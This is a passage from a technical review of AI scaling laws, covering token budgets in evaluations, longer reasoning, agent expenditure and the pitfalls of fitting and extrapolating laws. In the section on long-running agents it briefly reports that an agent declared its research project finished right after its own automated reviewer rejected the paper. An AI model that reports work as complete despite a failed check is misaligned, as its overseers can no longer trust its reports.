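McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran such a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same tools, prompts and budgets on five benchmarks. They also used results from two AISI cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different set of models.

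Each model attempted every task five times under each set of conditions. The limit for each run was between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting both the text the model read and the text it wrote. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model was told whether each answer was right.

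| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Points gained beyond the usual budget | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
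| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the others and changes how the gains should be interpreted. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little left to gain beyond the usual budgets. On TerminalBench, however, they raised the budget by only 37%, and the small gain they found is large relative to that increase. HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times the usual budget. The gains are also averages, and they vary widely between models. The gain on FrontierMath has a standard deviation of 11 points, and the test used only 12 problems.

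The team counted a curve as levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, scores rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. On TerminalBench and the institute's set of short hacking tasks, none had levelled off even at the largest budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, most curves levelled off between the usual budget and the largest one tested. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro followed no clear pattern, which is unsurprising because the average slope was almost exactly at the threshold.

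These curves can't fall, because a run counts as solved once any of its answers is right. Part of the gain therefore comes from repeated attempts, which raises the same selection problem as coverage. Allowing more than one answer added 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 without it. When the team counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

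### Newer models and larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also examined what improved between model generations. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on four of them the gains were concentrated on harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six.

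A small fixed budget can therefore understate progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons on its hacking tasks, using an 80% success threshold instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

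Progress is less even than these averages suggest. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Where the straight line comes from

AISI compared the length of each task for a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve it. The comparison covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow with human time at that rate, an hour-long task needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. (AISI's rounded examples, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, imply a steeper rise.)

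This relationship can produce a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Suppose a task that takes a person h minutes needs k × h^γ tokens, where k and γ are constants, and the agent always succeeds if it has enough tokens. With a budget of B tokens it can finish every task shorter than (B / k)^(1/γ) minutes. If the benchmark's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, each tenfold increase in budget brings the same share of them within reach:

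s = 100 / (γ × log₁₀(h_max / h_min))

where s is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase, and h_min and h_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest tasks. With γ equal to 1 and tasks from 1 minute to 1,000 minutes, the score rises by 33 points per tenfold increase. If the tasks range only from 6 minutes to 60, the same agent gains 100 points from a single tenfold increase. The line ends when the budget covers the longest task, or the longest one the model is capable of.

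Real agents often fail before using all their tokens, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why a slope measured on one benchmark does not apply to another. The slope also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its context. To avoid wasting tokens, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when three answers in a row meant the same thing. Without feedback, this rule ended over 90% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. A harness that pushed the model to try a different approach might have moved the plateau.

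Whether extra compute helps seems to depend most on feedback. AISI finds that it helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an attack, and little where feedback is weak or absent. In *Timely Machine* (2026), longer time limits clearly raised scores in interactive games but had little effect on machine-learning tasks, where the first few versions of the code often determined the result.

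### When more reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) reported cases where longer reasoning lowered accuracy. One suggested reason is that irrelevant details and misleading correlations are more likely to affect the answer when the chain of thought is longer. These results rule out a general law that more reasoning gives better answers, but they don't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy in ordinary use.

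In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of reasoning directly to see whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy on standard tests. When a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, and when it reached the limit, they forced it to answer. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters at 32 lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model rose by 8.7 points when the limit doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, by 7.3 points from 4,000 to 8,000, and by 1.1 points from 8,000 to 16,000. Accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and was 54.9% with 16,000.

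The evidence that accuracy levels off is more convincing than the evidence that it declines. With 60 problems and one answer to each, accuracy can change only in steps of 1.7 points, so a drop of 0.9 should be impossible. The paper's counts of right answers that later became wrong are also inconsistent. Each count is meant to include every such change from a given length onwards, so the counts should fall as that length increases, but they rise from 31 to 83.

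Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when R1 reasoned at length without being made to. Its accuracy was 54% on answers of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% on answers of 12,000 to 16,000. This is weak evidence that the extra reasoning caused the drop, because models write more when a problem is hard. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they evaluated spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, but this could happen even if extra reasoning always helped.

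Comparing several runs at the same problem removes that difficulty. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 software repairs four times each and ranked each model's four runs at a repair by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the models went back to view and edit the same files much more often. This still doesn't show that a smaller budget would have been better, since an agent that makes a mistake early will both spend more and fail more often.

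In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made five agents keep working until the record of each run reached a chosen length, starting a new run for each length. In search, coding, reasoning and tool use, accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though sometimes it fell from the start. One Qwen model improved at search up to a context of 112,000 tokens but not at 128,000. Summaries of earlier work and advice from a stronger model did not remove the plateau, although the advice raised scores.

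The AISI study measured something different, so its steady gains on TerminalBench don't necessarily contradict this result. Li and colleagues scored the agent's final answer, so a right answer that it later abandoned counted against it. The two studies' budgets are also in different units. An agent whose context grows evenly to 128,000 tokens over 40 turns reads about 2.6 million tokens in total, because it rereads the record at each turn. Together, the results suggest that agents often find more right answers in longer runs, but may fail to keep them without reliable feedback.

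### How much of recent progress came from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to estimate how much of reasoning models' gains came from RL itself and how much from the longer reasoning that RL made possible. The distinction matters for cost, because a developer pays for RL once but for longer reasoning on every query. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model.

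He first drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, then read off the score it would get with as few tokens as the base model used. The difference between that score and the base model's is the gain from RL at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at a fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
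|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that about half of the gain came from longer reasoning. They measured the effect of RL by switching off the reasoning model's hidden thinking. But the model's visible answers were still about twice as long as the base model's, so their figure for RL included some of the benefit of longer output. Ord's method corrects for this.

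His shares still depend on the order in which he adds the two changes. If the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, lengthening its answers first would have gained almost nothing, and he would have attributed nearly all the improvement to RL. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use longer reasoning. The 82% is therefore best read as the share of the improvement that users must pay for with each query, and we can infer little from it about how important RL was. It also comes from only one pair of models, both made by the same company, and Ord notes that the bigger question is what happens between successive generations of reasoning models.

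Later evidence suggests that models have improved substantially at a fixed reasoning length. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that Fable 5 at lower effort settings often matched or beat earlier models at their highest. According to Epoch AI, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

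Another objection is that not all growth in token use counts as scaling up reasoning. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons for the growth. Models now do larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, and they may spend more on a task relative to what a person would charge for it. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but it illustrates the argument with invented curves, not measurements.

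Ord agrees that if the length of agents' tasks and their costs both triple each year, the cost relative to human labour stays the same. But he thinks it plausible that the cost of the best performance has been growing exponentially, and if it grows faster than task length, the newest agents are becoming less competitive. AISI's power law partly supports Redwood Research, because an exponent of 1 or less means that longer tasks do not need more tokens per hour of human work. However, the law includes only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task and leaves out failed runs.

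### Agents with hours or days to work

More time can greatly improve an agent's results when it has a way to test its work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new tasks for training another model and are scored partly on whether the tasks are suitably difficult. An agent based on Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Most of the improvement came from getting the difficulty right, which the agent could do only by trying its drafts on that model and adjusting them.

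The largest-scale example AISI cites is Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

Agents don't always use the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two long research projects, and both used less than half of their budget for model use. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer again rejected the paper. In one run, the agent tried and ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. Because agents can use much less compute than an evaluator budgets, a curve plotted against the budget would level off for that reason alone.

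A developer can also divide a large token budget among several agents. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Splitting began to help at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

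These scores are achievable only if someone can pick out the successful run. In Li and colleagues' study, going from one run to four raised the share of tasks solved at least once by about half on average, but the agents often failed to choose the right run. Using GPT-5 as the judge generally worked less well than letting each model judge its own runs.

In both studies the agents worked independently. A team that splits a task and shares what it learns may do better, or mistakes may spread between its members and cancel the benefit. These results therefore cannot establish a scaling law for teams, which would require measuring teams of different sizes.

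### Spending on agents and on people

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that returns to spending diminish faster for agents than for people. Agents tend to either do a task more cheaply than a person or be unable to do it at all, so spending on an agent brings quick results at first and then very little.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) measures this. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. METR estimated the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each 1% reduction in training time takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500.

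METR then ran six agents, starting from a version that trained in about 86 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a 1.2% improvement and $10,000 buys 4%, so even the best agents were well behind that rate by the end. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs and could have been done for less. But the curves had flattened, so METR does not expect that this would have led to much larger improvements.

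The runs also show that a curve of the best result so far can mislead, because training times vary by chance and the best of many measurements keeps improving even if the program doesn't. When METR re-tested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, neither was faster than the starting version, although both models had appeared to make progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

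Running a good agent twice does not double the gain if both runs find the same improvements. METR compares the improvements to apples on a tree. An agent can pick only the apples within its reach, however long it works, but a person with a longer reach or a more capable agent can pick higher ones. In a separate note, METR (2026) gives some support for this view, reporting that new models typically make the most difference at high levels of spending.

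The human side of the estimate is rough. The method measures agents working alone, although a person working with an agent may do better than either alone. If agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's, the two curves may never cross, in which case there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research and development.

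## How extrapolations fail

A scaling law can match every run in its data and still give a bad forecast. The cause may be how researchers fitted the law, how far beyond the data they extrapolated it, or a change in how models behave at larger scale. Even if the law holds, a forecast of progress can fail because developers don't obtain the compute or text that the forecast assumes.

### Small choices in the fit

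*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes an interactive simulation of how fits go wrong. According to a Chinese news report on the post, DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), readers can change the precision of the recorded losses, the amount of noise and the range of runs, and see small changes produce very different forecasts.

A simple calculation shows how much the assumed floor matters. Suppose the true law for loss is L = 1.8 + 0.7 / x^0.18, where x is compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOPs. A team has runs at x = 1, 10 and 100, assumes a value for the floor, and fits a power law to the loss above it using the first and last runs.

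| Assumed floor | Exponent | Error at the middle run | Forecast at 1,000 times the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | +0.032 | 1.63 |
| 1.6 | 0.125 | +0.012 | 1.81 |
| 1.7 | 0.148 | +0.007 | 1.85 |
| 1.8 (true) | 0.180 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 1.9 | 0.233 | −0.011 | 1.94 |

Fits that assume a loss floor of 1.7 or 1.9 both miss the middle run's loss by about 0.01, roughly the accuracy with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read the Chinchilla losses off a chart. Yet their forecasts differ by more than all the loss that remains above the floor at the forecast scale. The first row shows the extreme case, a floor of zero. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* points out that early fits assumed this, which biased their exponents.

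The choice of runs can leave a law undetermined even with perfect measurements. Suppose the exponents for size and data are equal and every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. The joint law then reduces to

L = E + (A + B / 20^α) / N^α

and the runs reveal only the sum in brackets. With α at 0.35, the pairs A = 482, B = 1,000 and A = 700, B = 378 give the same loss for every such run. For a model with a billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by 0.085.

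*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* tested this with about 1,900 small models of 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, across four laws and five text datasets, fitting to runs that varied size and data more freely predicted held-out models better than fitting to runs at twelve fixed tokens-per-parameter ratios. The study also checked the ratios behind 24 published laws, and 13 failed its test for separating the effects of size and data. The Chinchilla runs passed, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most failures were fairly mild. A law fitted at one ratio can still forecast larger models at that ratio, but it becomes unreliable when a developer uses it to choose a different ratio.

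Researchers also have to decide how heavily to penalize large errors. Least squares penalizes each error by its square, so one odd run can tilt the whole curve. Hoffmann and colleagues used the *Huber loss*, which squares very small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. For example, suppose each of five runs uses ten times the compute of the one before, and their excess loss follows an exponent of 0.18, except that the smallest run's excess is 10% too high, perhaps because warmup took up much of its training. Least squares on the logarithms gives an exponent of 0.188, and its forecast of the excess at 1,000 times the compute of the largest run is 7% too low. Minimizing the absolute errors ignores the odd run and recovers 0.18. That is better if the run was faulty, but if the curve really bends, the fit ignores evidence of the bend.

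These failures can occur even when the fit has a high R². *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that a power law can account for most of the variation in data that don't follow one.

### When several laws fit equally well

The equal-compute method is also biased. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on noise-free artificial data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. It recovered the right answer almost perfectly when the exponents for model size and data were equal. When they differed, the lowest point of each parabola missed the true optimum by the same factor at every budget, so the method found the right exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute but recommended the wrong sizes.

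With the published Chinchilla exponents, this error was only about 5%. It can be much larger when the model sizes in an experiment aren't centred on the optimum. Czech and colleagues took the Llama 3 results from Meta's published chart and estimated that the parabola fits overestimated the optimal amount of text by about 60%. Because the loss changes slowly near the optimum, using that much text would waste only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Czech and colleagues suggest fitting the joint law directly instead of using parabolas.

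A direct fit can also fail because different constants can fit the same runs equally well but give very different extrapolations, as *Ambiguous Fits* demonstrates. The usual procedure starts a search from thousands of combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied this procedure to runs from four studies, including Llama 3, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run, at 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the curves by a factor of 14 in the best of the four cases and 146 in the worst.

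A better search for the best fit would remove some of this ambiguity, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on an artificial set of runs, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold in the compute they implied. Those two curves are extremes, and typical fits would differ less, but a single best fit doesn't show this range. The 60% figure for Llama 3 is also uncertain because it depends on the assumption that one direct fit is correct.

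Outsiders can rarely check how much these choices mattered. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe their curve-fitting method, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide scores or model checkpoints. Most of the papers that report their number of data points have fewer than 50. Only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how far a law can be extrapolated.

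### The two Chinchilla fits at a distance

The original 2022 joint law and its later correction show how an error grows as a law is extrapolated further. The table uses the constants printed in the 2022 paper and those from the re-fit.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 law | Loss, corrected law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.580 | 2.530 | −0.050 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 | +0.037 |
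| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.746 | 1.844 | +0.098 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 | +0.127 |

Rounding causes the difference in the first row. With the unrounded exponents, the two laws agree there to within about 0.003, and the gap at Chinchilla's size is a little over 0.05.

The laws can agree at small sizes because their differences offset each other. The 2022 law has a lower floor, but its data term shrinks more slowly, and at a billion parameters these two differences nearly cancel. As models grow, the size and data terms both approach zero, leaving only the gap of 0.127 between the floors, which no small run could have measured directly.

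A difference of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. Under the corrected law, reaching a loss of 1.844 takes 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. Under the printed 2022 law, about 340 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens would be enough. That is roughly 900 times less compute, and well below Llama 3's training compute.

Predictions diverge even more when one law has a floor on the loss and the other doesn't. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the 2020 and 2022 laws as functions of compute. They are similar over a limited range, but the 2020 law predicts that the loss halves with every millionfold increase in compute, while the 2022 law predicts that it never falls below 1.69. Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their 2020 law to hold that far.

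### Breaks in the curve

Even a perfect fit describes behaviour only within the range of data it was fitted to. Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions, which are also described in 机器之心Pro's *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026), a Chinese translation of part of Weng's post. With very little data, a model barely beats guessing. With more data, the error falls as a power law, and it finally flattens as it approaches the limit set by noise in the data.

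The joint law covers the last two regions but not the first. For a model trained on 1,000 tokens, the corrected version gives a loss of about 168, far above the 10.8 from guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Bryant and Liu designed their formula partly to fix this, by capping the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing.

Caballero and colleagues proposed a more general formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

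y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error and x is the input, such as data or compute. Below the break at d, the excess over the floor a falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds three more constants.

The formula fits a wide range of results in vision, language and reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary power law, it can describe the sudden improvement that some models show in arithmetic, and also *double descent*, where error falls, rises and falls again as a model or dataset grows. But it is much better at describing breaks already seen in the data than at predicting new ones.

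Suppose a break at d lowers the exponent from 0.2 to 0.1, with f at 0.25. At a tenth of d, the excess loss differs from the unbroken power law by 0.00025%, far too little for any experiment to detect. At a hundred times d, it is 58% higher than the unbroken law predicts. With a more gradual break, where f is 1, the difference at a tenth of d is about 1%, which careful measurements might detect. If a break is sharp, no formula can recover its position from runs that all lie well below it, a limit that Caballero and colleagues accept.

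The reversal in Oware and the RL recipe that became unstable both fit this description. A related problem in RL is that short runs can't identify a ceiling, even without a break.

### Whether theory can help

A theory could justify extrapolation if it explained why the power law holds and where it must stop. One leading explanation starts from the geometry of the data. Sharma and Kaplan argued in 2020 that realistic data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. In their account, a network with N parameters divides that surface into a number of small regions proportional to N and uses a simple approximation in each. If the surface has d dimensions, the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation shrinks as the square of the width, and the loss as the square of the error, so

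excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent is therefore 4/d, and it is small because the data have many dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial tasks whose dimension they could vary, and on image and language models.

The theory is hard to test on text, partly because the loss floor is unknown. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies between 11 and 12. The studies used different text, but most of the gap arises because the Chinchilla fit subtracts a floor and the 2020 fit does not.

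Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed a different explanation, in which a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to N. The excess loss comes from the skills it hasn't learned, whose shares add up to a total proportional to N^(−α). The August 2026 blog post *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* similarly attributes scaling laws to the increasingly rare features of natural data.

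In its simplest form, the skills theory also predicts the exponent for data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it learns from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the size exponent, α. If α is 0.348, the data exponent should be about 0.26. The original Chinchilla value of 0.285 was fairly close, but the corrected value is 0.366, about five standard errors too high. Lovelace and colleagues also found larger exponents for data than for size on both of their web-text datasets. These results are evidence against the simple version, though models may not learn skills in the strict order it assumes.

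Neither theory justifies extrapolation by itself, because each replaces an assumption about the curve with one about the data. The geometric theory requires the surface to keep the same dimension at ever finer detail. The other requires skill frequencies to keep following the same power law among skills too rare for any current model to have learned. If those rare skills ran out sooner than the law implies, the loss would reach its floor faster than predicted, and if they were more common, progress would slow.

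A theory that predicted exponents from measurements of the text would be more useful. The web post *scaling laws* describes work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), who derive the data exponent from two statistics of a corpus. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. Researchers can measure such statistics without training a series of large models, so they can test the theory before using it for planning. The theory still wouldn't cover everything developers do. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, for example, limits its account to pretraining and notes that RL changes matters again.

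### What the law requires and what developers can buy

A compute law predicts the loss for a given compute budget, but not whether anyone will have that budget. The compute needed for equal improvements also rises much faster than the term "power law" might suggest. The table starts from Chinchilla and uses the corrected law, whose compute exponent is about 0.178. The last column assumes that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite.

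| Loss | Compute needed (FLOPs) | Increase over the row above | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.974 | 5.9 × 10²³ | | |
| 1.944 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 times | 0.9 |
| 1.914 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 times | 1.1 |
| 1.884 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 8 times | 1.5 |
| 1.854 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 28 times | 2.4 |
| 1.824 | 2 × 10³¹ | about 11,000 times | 6.7 |

Each cut of 0.03 removes a larger share of the remaining excess above the floor, so each requires a larger multiple of compute. The last rows depend heavily on the floor of 1.817. If the true floor is lower, they greatly overstate the compute needed.

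Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that compute in these laws is best read as an abstract amount of work by the model, separate from the resources a developer spends to carry it out. Continued progress despite diminishing returns then depends on repeatedly doubling efficiency. At constant spending, the 28-fold step would take almost five doublings, and the 11,000-fold step more than 13.

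Physical limits may stop the growth in compute before then. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs would be feasible by the end of the decade, with electric power as the tightest limit and chip production next. If compute grows fourfold a year from Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2024, it reaches 1.6 × 10²⁹ in 2030, just under that estimate. Text could become scarce earlier. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs would use the entire estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens once, although repeating the data a few times would allow larger runs.

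Developers may also choose to use less compute than they could. The same growth from Llama 3 would have given about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2026, at least six times what most of that year's Claude models used. Forecasting a future model's loss by date therefore requires a forecast of compute as well as a scaling law, and the compute forecast may well be less reliable.

### The record so far

Several forecasts covered great distances and did well, which seems hard to square with the 14- to 146-fold ambiguity in *Ambiguous Fits*.

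| Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | at least 10,000 times the compute | Very accurate |
| Llama 3's science score | 3,800 times the compute | Slightly too low |
| MAI-Base-2's loss | about 130 times the compute | Within 0.3% |
| Rating in Craftax | 100 times the compute | 81 points too high |
| Best model size for Gopher's budget, by the 2020 law | over 500 times the model size | About 11 times too large |

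Part of the explanation is that the successful forecasts of loss were easier to make. OpenAI and Meta's *Universal scaling law* predicted final loss along a single planned path, using a three-constant law in compute alone. They did not need to separate the effects of size and data. Because the loss curve is so flat at large scales, a forecast can also be accurate about loss but far off about the compute needed to reach it. And companies choose which forecasts to publish, usually after they know the result, so the successes in the table probably overstate how often such forecasts work.

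Most forecasts that missed a slowdown extended a curve with no floor or ceiling, such as the power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their RL results. The joint law also predicted too much improvement when Sardana and colleagues extended it to much longer training.

People can also report that scaling laws missed a slowdown when there was none. In November 2024, a commentary in OODA Loop claimed that large models then in development were less powerful than the scaling laws had predicted. That claim was about the models' ability rather than their loss, so it could not show that any scaling law had failed.

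Forecasters have also missed accelerations, often because they treated the results of one method as a limit on all methods. A line fitted to the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 would have predicted only about half of the later gains. Extending OpenAI's loss trend from before 2026 would have missed most of the drop in loss that year.

Extrapolating from small models can also wrongly predict that performance will keep falling with scale. On hindsight neglect, a betting task, performance fell as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.
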